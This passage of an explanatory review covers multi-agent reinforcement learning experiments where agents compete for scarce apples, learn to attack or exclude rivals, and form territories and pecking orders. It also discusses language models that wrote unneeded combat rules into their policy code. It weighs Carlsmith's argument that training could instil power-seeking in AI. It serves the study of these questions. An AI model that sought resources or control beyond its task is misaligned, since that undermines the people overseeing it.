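# Emergent competition for scarce resources in multi-agent reinforcement learning

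## Learning agents, shared resources and the question of ambition

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs by trial and error in a shared environment. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) put two programs into a simple video game and rewarded them only for collecting apples. When apples were scarce, the programs learned to shoot each other with a beam that temporarily removed the target from the game, although hits earned no reward.

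Researchers disagree about what results like this mean. Competition of this kind might give an AI system something like human ambition, or it might only teach the system moves that work in one game. Understanding the debate requires some terms from reinforcement learning and game theory.

### Reward, policy and value

In this field, an agent is anything that receives observations from an environment and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on those observations, and is now usually a neural network. After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a number calculated with a formula the designers wrote. A cleaning robot might get 1 point for every patch of dirt it picks up, and its policy determines from the camera image whether it turns left or drives on.

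Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, write the target for agent $i$ as the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{i,t}$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing, and an agent trained that way has little use for any action that pays off slowly.

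One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After every step the method corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the reward the agent got plus what it now expects to get, and what it had expected before. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it takes a random one, so it also tries actions it would never have chosen from its estimates.

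The term with $\gamma$ in it lets an action that earns no reward gain value from what follows it. Suppose there is food worth 10 points behind a closed door, and opening the door earns 0. The agent first learns that standing before the open door is worth about 10. Since opening the door leads there, its estimated value then climbs towards 9.9 if $\gamma = 0.99$. In the same way, hitting a rival gains value if more food tends to follow, even if the designer gives no reward for the attack itself.

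### Several learners at once

When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. In Leibo and colleagues' setup, each agent learns independently and treats the others as part of the environment, without reasoning about what they are learning. Because the others are also learning, this environment keeps changing. For example, a route that was safe early in training becomes dangerous once a rival learns to wait beside it.

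Self-play is a special case in which an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. It is attractive because the opponent improves whenever the agent does. Zhang and colleagues cite the programs that surpassed human experts at Go as examples.

Game theorists sort such situations by how the players' payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game the payoffs add up to zero, as in chess, where the winner gets +1 and the loser −1. At the other extreme, all players share one score, like two cooks who earn points only for the dishes their kitchen sends out. Mixed-motive games lie in between, as when two firms in a joint venture both want the product to sell but each wants the larger share of the proceeds. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a test platform for mixed-motive games, treats the balance between cooperation and rivalry as continuously adjustable.

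The kind of game an experiment uses affects how to interpret fighting between agents. In a zero-sum game, one agent's gain is its rival's loss, so an agent that learns to hurt its rival has simply learned the task. In a mixed-motive game, the agents could leave each other alone, and both might do better that way. If they fight anyway, something in the circumstances must have made fighting advantageous.

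### Social dilemmas

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. Staying silent counts as cooperation with the other suspect, and testifying counts as defection. Four payoffs describe the game: $R$, the reward for mutual cooperation; $P$, the punishment for mutual defection; $T$, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; and $S$, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Leibo and colleagues give them these values, where higher is better:

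| Payoff to one player | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | $R = 3$ | $S = 0$ |
| The player defects | $T = 4$ | $P = 1$ |

A player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, they get 1 each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

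A game with two choices is a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

1. $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being the sucker.
3. $2R > T + S$: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma meets all of these conditions. It meets the third, for example, because two cooperators earn a total of 6 points a round, while two players who take turns exploiting each other earn a total of 4.

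Greed and fear here refer to features of the payoffs and imply no feeling in the player. A game can have one without the other. In Chicken ($R=3$, $S=1$, $T=4$, $P=0$), only greed gives a reason to defect, because mutual defection is the worst outcome. In the Stag Hunt ($R=4$, $S=0$, $T=3$, $P=1$), nobody gains by betraying a loyal partner, and the only reason to defect is the risk that the partner will defect first. This makes ambition hard to infer from behavior, because an agent that strikes first may be trying to gain more or to avoid the sucker's payoff, and its action looks the same in both cases.

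In a table like this, cooperation is a single choice. In a world where agents move about, it is a long sequence of actions that an agent has to learn, and it may be much harder or much easier to learn than defection. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies. They measure some behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and choose two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperative, and those above the upper one count as defecting. They then play the policies against each other in every pairing and enter the average total rewards in the four cells. If these values meet the four conditions, the game is a sequential social dilemma. The labels depend on where the researchers set the thresholds, and many policies may belong to neither group. The definition is still in use, though. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) applies it to games in which the two players have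 different payoffs, and checks the conditions for each player separately.

### Common-pool resources

In many of the experiments, agents draw on a shared stock. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes its definition of a common-pool resource from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. The resource must be non-excludable, meaning that users cannot easily keep one another out, and subtractable, meaning that what one user takes is gone for the rest. Fish in a harbour qualify, since keeping other boats away would take something like a naval blockade. A house does not, because its owner can lock the door. Public safety is non-excludable, but it is not subtractable, since one person's enjoyment of it leaves as much for everybody else.

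Suppose ten crews fish one bay, and each fish caught now leaves three fewer next season, a loss the crews share equally. The crew that catches the fish gains 1 and bears only 0.3 of the loss, so it keeps fishing. A single owner of the bay would gain 1 and lose 3, and so would stop. The ten crews keep fishing until the stock is low, and each ends up worse off than if all had held back. This is a social dilemma with many players, in which a crew can defect without hostility, just by taking another fish. Pérolat and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, find the same structure in groundwater, pastures, irrigation systems and geosynchronous orbit.

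### Tactic, habit and ambition

People also fight over scarce goods and deplete fisheries. They pursue rank and wealth long after their needs are met, which some writers attribute to our evolutionary past. Zador and LeCun, in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), argue that AI systems have no drive to dominate because they never went through natural selection. Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), likewise traces that drive to our ancestors' competition for resources, and argues that developers select AI for usefulness instead. One reply is that AI agents can also compete during training. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that large multi-agent training environments resemble evolution in some respects.

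Apart from any historical evidence, a capable planner has a reason to acquire money, energy and control, because they help with nearly any aim. Carlsmith observes that few people set out to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Power-seeking of this sort depends on the opportunities available.

Ambition here means a standing disposition to seek resources, rank or control beyond what the present task requires. Carlsmith mentions one way an AI system might develop it. If having power correlated with good performance during training, the system could come to value power for its own sake.

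From the outside, a tactic or a habit is easy to mistake for ambition. Suppose several agents compete to deliver parcels and share one fuel pump that often runs dry, and one of them learns to drain the pump before its rivals arrive. If this is a tactic, the agent will stop once fuel is plentiful, because draining the pump no longer helps. If it is a habit, the agent will keep queueing at the pump even with a full tank. If it is an ambitious disposition, the agent will also try to gain power over the others in a trading game with no pump or parcels, by buying up goods it has no use for or looking for some other means of control. Only in this last case does the agent find new ways to pursue the same aim where the old ones are useless.

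Artificial agents sometimes keep habits that are no longer useful. Carlsmith retells, at second hand, an experiment by Ackley and Littman, who evolved simulated creatures in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. Selection no longer acted on them by then, because nothing a creature does after reproducing changes how many offspring it has. Carlsmith has only a thought experiment, borrowed from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, to illustrate a goal that carries over to new environments. An agent learns to leave mazes whose exits are all marked with a green arrow. In a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it may skilfully find the arrow and ignore the exit. That agent would have a disposition to find arrows, which is much less than ambition.

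Tactics, habits and dispositions all produce the same behaviour in the game that trained an agent, so researchers have to change something to tell which one the agent has. Making the scarce resource plentiful separates tactics from the other two, and moving the agent to an unfamiliar game separates habits from dispositions. If the agent is still learning during the test, a habit that has become useless may fade within a few thousand rounds and be mistaken for a tactic. Leibo and colleagues used a learning method that is also a leading theory of how animals form habits, and they say their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit", without deliberation.

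The experiments also differ in whether competition is part of the training. Some train agents through competition, so that every win and loss alters the policy. Others describe a world of scarcity to a finished language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of human writing, and record what it does. As Heylighen points out, such a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training is over. The model can react to earlier rounds because the record of play is part of the text it reads, but losing does not change its weights. If it hoards, the rounds it has just played did not train it to. It may have picked up the tendency from the many examples of hoarding in human writing or from some earlier stage of training, or it may have worked out during the experiment that hoarding would be to its advantage. Such an experiment can show how a finished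 model behaves when resources are scarce, but researchers have to train agents through competition to find out whether competition instils the behaviour.

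## How scarcity made aggression pay in the apple-gathering game

In Gathering, the apple game of Leibo and colleagues, two players move about a small grid, and each earns 1 point for every apple it picks up. A new apple appears on the same square $N_{\text{apple}}$ steps later. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits "tag" a player, removing it from the game for $N_{\text{tagged}}$ steps. Hits and tags don't add or subtract points, so a player can gain from firing only by collecting apples that its absent rival would otherwise have taken.

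### Two networks learning side by side

Each agent sees a coloured picture of the grid that reaches 15 squares ahead of it and 10 to either side. It then picks one of eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, shooting, or standing still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and training lasts 40 million steps, or about 40,000 episodes.

The agents learn by Q-learning, and each keeps its estimates in its own neural network, called a deep Q-network. The network takes the picture as input and outputs an estimate for each of the eight actions. Each agent also stores its most recent 100,000 steps and trains its network on random samples from them, adjusting the weights to reduce the squared error in its estimates. The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 0.99. The two networks share nothing, so one agent's learning affects the other only by slowly changing the experience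 that the other stores.

At first the agents act entirely at random, so about one action in eight is a shot, and a few of these shots hit. An agent first discovers the benefit of tagging through these hits. The share of random actions falls steadily during training, to one in ten.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired its beam, divided by the time both players were in the game. This "beam-use rate" was higher when apples came back more slowly or tagged players stayed out longer. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the rate, it almost always raised it.

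### When tagging pays

Agents fought more when a hit removed a player for longer, because its rival could then gather apples alone for more steps. The original work calls the length of a removal the "conflict cost", which makes this result sound odd, but only the player that gets hit bears this cost.

The numbers in this example illustrate the trade-off and do not come from the experiment. Suppose an agent can gather at most 0.5 apples a step. It gathers nothing during the 8 steps it takes to line up two hits, and a tag then removes the rival for 25 steps. The rival never fires back, and the agents share the apples equally while both are picking.

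| Apples arriving per step | Each agent's share in peace | What one agent gathers alone | Gain from 25 steps alone | Cost of 8 steps of aiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 |

With a supply of 0.4, the agent loses 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 apples while aiming. Once the rival has gone, it gathers an extra 0.2 apples a step, or 5.0 over the 25 steps, so it gains far more than it loses. With a supply of 0.8, a lone agent cannot pick fast enough to gather all of its rival's share. It gains only 0.1 apples a step, which is too little to make up for the apples lost while aiming. With a supply of 1.0, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so removing one does not help the other gather more.

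Under these assumptions, tagging yields a net gain only when the supply is below about 0.76. If a tag removed a player for only 5 steps, then even at a supply of 0.4 the agent would give up 1.6 apples to gain 1.0, so it would do better to keep picking. This calculation therefore reproduces both patterns in the beam-use rate by counting only apples gained and lost.

### Greed and fear in the payoff table

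To see what happens when either player can attack, Leibo and colleagues played whole policies against each other and built a payoff table for each combination of apple supply and removal time. The cooperators were agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, while the defectors were trained with scarce apples and long removals. Most of the tables that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear motivate defection.

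The made-up numbers give such a table when the supply is 0.6. In this example, a round lasts 33 steps, with 8 for aiming and 25 for the removal, and each player has an even chance of hitting first when both aim.

| Apples for one player | The other only picks | The other tags |
|---|---|---|
| The player only picks | $R = 9.9$ | $S = 4.0$ |
| The player tags | $T = 12.5$ | $P = 6.25$ |

Two peaceful players each gather 0.3 apples a step, or 9.9 over the 33-step round. A player that tags a peaceful rival gathers nothing for the 8 steps it spends aiming, then 0.5 apples a step for the remaining 25, for a total of 12.5. The rival has the apples to itself during those 8 steps and gets 4.0. When both players aim, neither gathers anything for 8 steps. The one that hits first then gets 12.5 and the other gets nothing, for an average of 6.25.

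Greed is the incentive to attack a peaceful rival, which raises a player's payoff from 9.9 to 12.5. Fear is the incentive to attack a rival that also attacks, since doing so yields 6.25 rather than 4.0. Fear arises in the real game for much the same reason. Two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

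If the supply in the example rises to 0.9, two peaceful players get 14.85 each. Greed is no longer a motive for attacking, because a lone player still cannot gather more than 12.5. Fear still is, because firing at an attacker yields 6.25 while holding back yields 4.0. An agent would therefore have a reason to attack only if its rival did.

### Wolfpack, where cooperation is the harder skill

In Gathering, playing peacefully is simpler than attacking. A peaceful agent has to find apples and can almost ignore the other player, while an attacker has to follow a moving target, turn towards it and hit it twice. In Wolfpack, the second game in the experiment, cooperating is harder than acting alone.

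Two wolves chase a prey through a grid with obstacles. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward. The reward is $r_{\text{lone}}$ if only one wolf is within the radius and the larger $r_{\text{team}}$ if both are. The bonus reflects the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Defection here means hunting alone and involves no attack on the other wolf.

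The wolves hunted together more often when the team bonus was larger and when the capture radius was wider. In some runs they met first and then went after the prey as a pair. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it until its partner arrived. The wolves were not rewarded for waiting, nor were the apple-pickers for tagging. The payoff tables for Wolfpack included all three classic dilemmas, Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

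Some settings of Gathering and Wolfpack thus have the same kind of payoff table, and a game theorist given only the table would treat them as the same problem. Leibo and colleagues argue that the table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. Their evidence comes from a third set of runs, in which they changed the agents instead of the environment.

### Patience, experience and network size

In both games, more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of an attack comes late. In the made-up example, the effect is large when the supply is 0.4 and every apple is discounted from the moment the agent starts to aim. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives up 1.5 apples to aim and gains 4.1 from having the apples to itself. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives up 1.1 and gains only 0.8, so it keeps picking, although an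 attack would have got it more apples in the end. Where apples were very plentiful, even the most patient agents did not learn to attack.

Agents that stored a million past steps instead of 100,000 defected less in both games. In Gathering, more experience of the other player's habits improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. In Wolfpack, the extra experience gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt as a pair.

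Increasing network size was the only change that made agents more aggressive in one game and more cooperative in the other. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering and hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by the larger networks' greater ability to learn the harder skill in each game. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples, and coordinating a hunt is harder than chasing prey alone.

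This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment did not isolate it. One way to test it would be to give the players a beam that aims itself. If small networks fire less often because aiming is hard for them, small and large networks should then fire about equally often.

### Are smarter agents more aggressive?

News coverage simplified the Gathering result. HuffPost's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* reported that agents became more aggressive as their networks became more sophisticated. SiliconANGLE's *DeepMind's AIs can fight or cooperate* (2017) reported that "a smarter AI was more likely to be aggressive". A summary from DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory where the researchers worked, gave the headlines some support. In that summary, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) wrote that the larger networks tagged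 more at every level of scarcity.

In Wolfpack, agents with larger networks hunted alone less often, which contradicts the press's reading that greater capacity makes agents less cooperative in general. SiliconANGLE reported this Wolfpack result a few lines after giving that reading. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* correctly attributed the Gathering result to the complexity of aiming, which led agents with less capacity to fall back on looking for apples.

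Each pair of agents trained at one fixed rate of apple supply, and the aggressive pairs were those trained where apples were always scarce. HuffPost and Engadget instead described agents that turned on each other as the apples ran low.

Attacking in Gathering takes skill and brings its reward late, so it requires an agent with enough capacity and patience. A narrower worry therefore remains, because developers want both qualities in AI systems for other reasons. A more capable agent is more likely to find a difficult strategy that earns reward, whether that strategy is attack or cooperation. The environment determines which of the two is rewarded, and a designer can often change this, for example by shortening the time that a tagged player is out of the game.

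Mike Loukides, a writer at the technology publisher O'Reilly, thought the experiment taught us nothing. In *Artificial intelligence* (2017), he argued that a program will naturally fire at its opponent if the game lets it, and that anyone who dislikes the result should not give the program a gun. He is right that the agents had no scruples to overcome. But they had the same beam in every version of the game and used it much less when apples were plentiful, so having a gun does not explain how often they fired. He also compared the shooting to DeepMind's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, which took aggression too. The comparison is weak because Go is a zero-sum game, whereas two agents in Gathering could often both have collected more by leaving each other alone.

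The data do support one of Loukides's conclusions, that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy and never out of fright or for fun.

### Limits of the experiment

The beam-use rates don't show whether agents shot as a tactic or out of habit. It would be a habit if agents trained with scarce apples kept shooting at a supply where shooting only lost them apples. Leibo and colleagues did have these agents play at other levels of supply to fill in the payoff tables, but the published results report the kind of game that resulted, not how often the agents fired.

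No one tested the agents for ambition either, which would require a different game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) points out that such tests are hard to run because a policy generally cannot move between games whose observations and actions may differ. Melting Pot instead keeps the game the same and introduces unfamiliar players. Gathering and Wolfpack share an image format and a list of eight actions, so researchers could have placed an agent trained in Gathering into Wolfpack. It probably would not have behaved sensibly there, because a network that has only seen apples and one rival has had little chance to form a general idea of resources or power.

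In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied independent learners in similar grid games, including a laser-tag game in which a tag earns a point. They found that policies could overfit to the agents they had trained with and do worse with others. The overfitting was more severe when agents could see less of the world. An agent's seemingly general skill at fighting may therefore be partly a set of responses to one familiar rival.

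The networks were also tiny by modern standards. By default, they had two hidden layers of 32 units each, or about 34,000 parameters if the layers were fully connected.

The number of players may matter more than it seems to. With two players, the tagger gets the whole benefit of removing its rival. If ten agents share 2.0 apples a step, each still gets 0.2, as in the first row of the example, but removing one raises everyone else's share only to 0.22. The tagger gains about 0.56 apples over 25 steps and gives up the same 1.6 apples as before to aim, while the other eight agents each gain as much as the tagger without doing anything. A self-interested agent should therefore leave the tagging to others.

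That argument depends on everyone competing for every apple. On a large map, an agent competes mainly with whoever is nearby, and a fight between two neighbours is much like the two-player game. *MAgent* (2017), which presents a platform for training very large numbers of agents, includes a gathering game in which agents can eat food or kill others to monopolise it. After training, the agents rushed for the food first, but when two came close to each other, they tried to kill each other. The rules differ from those of Gathering, so this isn't a replication, but it does show that a large population isn't enough to prevent aggression.

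In Gathering, apples always grow back, no matter how many the agents pick, so agents cannot ruin their own supply. They can do so in the game used in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, where the stock needs time to recover.

### Language models write policies for the same game

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), Víctor Gallego had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the policy for Gathering as a short computer program. Ten agents ran the program on a map with about 120 apple squares. Apples came back after 25 steps, and two hits removed a player for 25 steps. Unlike Leibo's agents, the program could read the position of every player and every apple. After each trial the model received the results and revised its code, three times in all.

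Gallego varied the information the model received between revisions. In one condition, it received its previous code and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received measures of efficiency, equality, sustainability and "peace", with a definition of each. Both conditions used the same instruction to maximise the reward per agent.

Given only the average reward, a model assigned each agent a vertical strip of the map to harvest and added rules for combat. Under these rules, an agent fired at once if its next hit would remove an opponent, chased a wounded opponent up to eight squares away, and fired on anyone within two squares. It ran if one more hit would remove it. Given the extra measures as well, a model wrote a program that assigned every square to the agent that could reach it soonest. Each agent picked the apples in its own territory or waited where one was about to return,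 and never fired.

The scores give little support to the idea that better information makes language models peaceful. About 120 squares, each growing one apple every 25 steps, can yield at most 4.8 apples a step. Gemini's programs collected 4.58 with the reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, and Claude's collected 3.47 and 3.53. Where fighting occurred, it seems to have reduced the harvest only slightly on average. The definition of peace given to the model also specified that a higher value meant less aggression. Gallego presented the measures as background information and not as targets, but such a definition could easily act as a hint.

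The programs did far better than a conventional Q-learning agent, which collected 0.77 apples a step. But that agent was a fairly weak baseline, because it used a table of hand-made features and trained for 1,000 episodes, compared with about 40,000 for the 2017 agents.

A more basic difference is that all ten agents ran the same program, and the model's goal was their average reward. An agent that shot another therefore removed a copy of itself, whose apples would have counted toward the same average. In a follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), Gallego acknowledges that a shared program turns the dilemma into a problem of joint coordination. Peaceful territories are then simply the result of good planning by a single author.

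The combat rules are the stranger result, because fighting brought no benefit under these terms. The instructions may have led the model to treat the task as combat, since they described a tagging beam that removes rivals and supplied ready-made functions for aiming it. The rules may also reflect the many games in the model's training text where players are supposed to shoot opponents. Either way, the model's weights stayed fixed, so it did not learn to fight from competition in Gathering.

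The follow-up used four agents and had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrite the prompts, feedback and helper code that the first model worked with. The second model's only goal in Gathering was to maximize the total number of apples collected per step. All four runs started between 0.03 and 2.42 apples per step and ended between 2.47 and 2.52. The solutions divided up the map and timed each agent's arrival to when the apples reappeared. The agents ended with nearly equal shares, even though equality wasn't part of the goal, because four agents in this game pick the most apples when they keep out of each other's way.

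Real rivalry would need programs with separate authors and separate scores, and Gallego lists agents with different code as future work. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) scored each language-model agent separately in a related game where a patch picked bare never recovers. Every team picked its entire orchard bare before time ran out.

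## Depletion, territory and rank among learning agents

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* introduced the commons game, in which agents can ruin their own supply of apples, unlike the players in Gathering. Twelve agents move around a large grid, and each earns 1 point per apple it collects. A collected apple can regrow only while other apples are growing within two squares of its place, and it regrows sooner when there are more of them.

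| Apples growing within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if the neighbours stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never returns |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Thinning a dense patch to one or two apples slows its regrowth tenfold. If an agent takes the last apple, nothing regrows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps.

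The agents learn by the same method as the Gathering players and use networks of the same size. They also carry a beam, which is five squares wide. One hit removes a player for 25 steps, whereas Gathering required two hits. Hits still don't add or subtract points.

An agent that had a small map to itself learned to harvest without exhausting the apples. The learning method can therefore produce restraint when the agent that holds back also gets the later apples. With twelve agents, an apple that one spares may go to another.

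### How the group fared as its members improved

A single agent's score says little about the state of a shared orchard, so Pérolat and colleagues followed four measures of the whole group:

- Efficiency is the number of apples that all agents together collect per step.
- Sustainability is the average step at which they collect them. A steady harvest over 1,000 steps gives about 500, and a group that strips the orchard early scores far lower.
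- Peace is the average number of agents in play at any step, so it cannot exceed twelve.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.

With $R^i$ for the total reward of agent $i$ and $N$ for the number of agents, equality is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

Equal shares give 1. If one of twelve agents took everything, the result would be about 0.08.

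At the start of training, the agents wander at random and pick up apples they come across. The orchard stays full, and the group collects nearly as many apples as it ever will. Over roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents learn to head for dense patches of apples. They also learn not to fire the beam, because hitting another agent gains them nothing while apples are plentiful. Pérolat and colleagues call this phase naivety.

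In the second phase, tragedy, the agents have learned to pick apples faster than they regrow, and the orchard is bare about halfway through an episode. At the low point of this phase, the group collects less than half as many apples as it did when its members acted at random, even though every agent has become better at picking.

In the third phase, maturity, which begins at about episode 1,500, the harvest recovers and eventually rises slightly above its original level. The agents have learned to tag each other rather than to spare apples. At first they tagged each other where hardly any apples were left, since removing a rival there let the tagger take an apple that the rival would have taken. With further training, they did so where apples were more and more plentiful. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability rose.

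Conflict preserved the apples because a tagged agent cannot pick any. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an orchard can replace 0.6 apples a step and that each of twelve agents picks 0.1. Together they pick 1.2, and the orchard is eventually stripped. If six agents are always out of the game, the rest pick 0.6 and the orchard survives. When each tag removes an agent for 25 steps, keeping six out takes about one successful tag every four steps. When Pérolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode, and sustainability was much lower. Each agent tagged others to get more apples for itself, and the surviving stock was a by-product.

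The spread of tagging to times when apples are more plentiful matters for the question of ambition because it looks like aggression that continues after it is needed. It could still be a sound tactic. In Gathering, a tag gained the shooter only the apples its rival would have picked. Here, unpicked apples also help others grow, so removing a rival early may benefit the shooter even while the patch is full. The tagging could also be a habit, if networks that learned to fire in a bare patch also fired in fuller ones that looked similar. To tell the two apart, someone would have to move the trained agents to an orchard that always regrows and see whether they stop tagging.

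Not every group reaches the third phase, in which fighting saves the stock. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced all three phases with Q-learning, then switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a more widely used method that adjusts the policy using the agent's latest play. The PPO agents stayed in the tragedy phase however long they trained and whatever settings the researchers tried. Caftory and colleagues suggest that once everyone overharvests, PPO agents have only overharvesting to learn from, whereas Q-learning agents can still learn from stored older experience. Q-learning doesn't guarantee a recovery either. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten Q-learning agents in a similar game, where the harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training and then declined to about 50.

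### Territory and lasting leads

If removing rivals protects the apples, an agent that could keep all others out of one area should be able to harvest there indefinitely, like the sole owner of a fishing bay. Pérolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to do this by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents.

That agent took over a small part of the map and used the beam to keep the others out. It moved less than they did and collected more apples. Apples generally survived inside its territory, while the other eleven agents stripped most of the rest of the map. Fishing communities have sometimes divided up their waters in a similar way, and so have human volunteers in laboratory versions of the game. The tagging agent didn't need a different reward to leave apples unpicked in its territory, because it could expect to collect them later.

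In the next experiment all twelve agents had beams, and the researchers varied the walls. One map divided the apples among four walled regions with a single entrance each. Another added two entrances to each region, and a third had no walls. A fourth was like the first, except that the apples in one region were packed more closely and so grew back faster. Inequality was greater on the maps with single entrances, where one agent could guard a whole region from the doorway.

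The researchers also tracked the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes through the rest of training. It had no lasting advantage on the maps with several entrances or no walls. On the single-entrance map with equal regions, it kept its lead for a long time before the others caught up. On the map with one richer region, the others had still not caught up by the end of training.

All twelve agents had the same kind of network, learning rule and reward. An agent gained a lasting lead when it learned to exclude others slightly before they learned to do the same, on a map where exclusion was easy and one place was worth more than the rest. Moving a few walls made such leads disappear, so they were not evidence that the leading agent had an unusual drive to control territory, although the final episodes alone could give that impression.

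### Why all the agents end up tagging

With more than two players, a payoff table becomes unwieldy, so Pérolat and colleagues used a Schelling diagram. It assumes that each agent chooses between two policies, here one that tags and one that does not. One line shows a tagger's average payoff for each possible number of non-taggers in the group, a second shows a non-tagger's, and a third shows the average over everyone.

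The following made-up numbers have the same general pattern as the diagram after 3,000 episodes of training:

| Non-taggers among the twelve | Apples per tagger | Apples per non-tagger | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – | 40 |
| 1 | 45 | 34 | 44.1 |
| 6 | 75 | 32 | 53.5 |
| 7 | 90 | 30 | 55 |
| 12 | – | 20 | 20 |

The group does best when seven agents refrain from tagging, but each of those seven gets only 30 apples. Any one of them could get 75 by starting to tag, even though the group's average would fall to 53.5. The remaining non-taggers can also gain by tagging, until all twelve tag and get 40 each. An agent that then stopped on its own would drop to 34, so none does. In the real diagram too, an agent did better by tagging whatever the others did. Everyone tagging was therefore the Nash equilibrium, although the group as a whole did best with seven non-taggers.

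The effect of one agent giving up tagging changed during training. After 500 episodes, it left all the others worse off. After 3,000 episodes, if more than five agents were already non-taggers, another one helped the taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. A plausible reason is that taggers can easily keep a non-tagger out of their territory, so it crowds into the area that the other non-taggers share.

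The diagram compares two policies that came out of this training, and the agents that did not tag overharvested. It therefore does not show that some violence is good for a group in general. A group that spared its last apples without fighting, which neither policy did, might well do better than any mixture in the diagram.

At this equilibrium, tagging was still worthwhile for the individual agent, even though free-riding should discourage it in a large group, where most of the benefit goes to bystanders. The shooter probably kept much of the gain because one hit was enough to tag a rival, the beam was wide, and agents competed mostly with those nearby.

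### Pecking orders

Territory gives an agent an advantage in one place. Rank gives it an advantage over particular individuals wherever they meet. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for rank in a much simpler setting, with no map and no apples. Their agents played a version of Chicken in which each player chooses "hawk" or "dove":

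| Points to one player | The other plays dove | The other plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| The player plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| The player plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

The researchers trained 300 populations of six agents each. Each episode paired the six agents at random, and each pair played one round. An agent observed only its opponent's number, from 0 to 5. Each agent had its own network, trained with PPO, and played only members of its own population.

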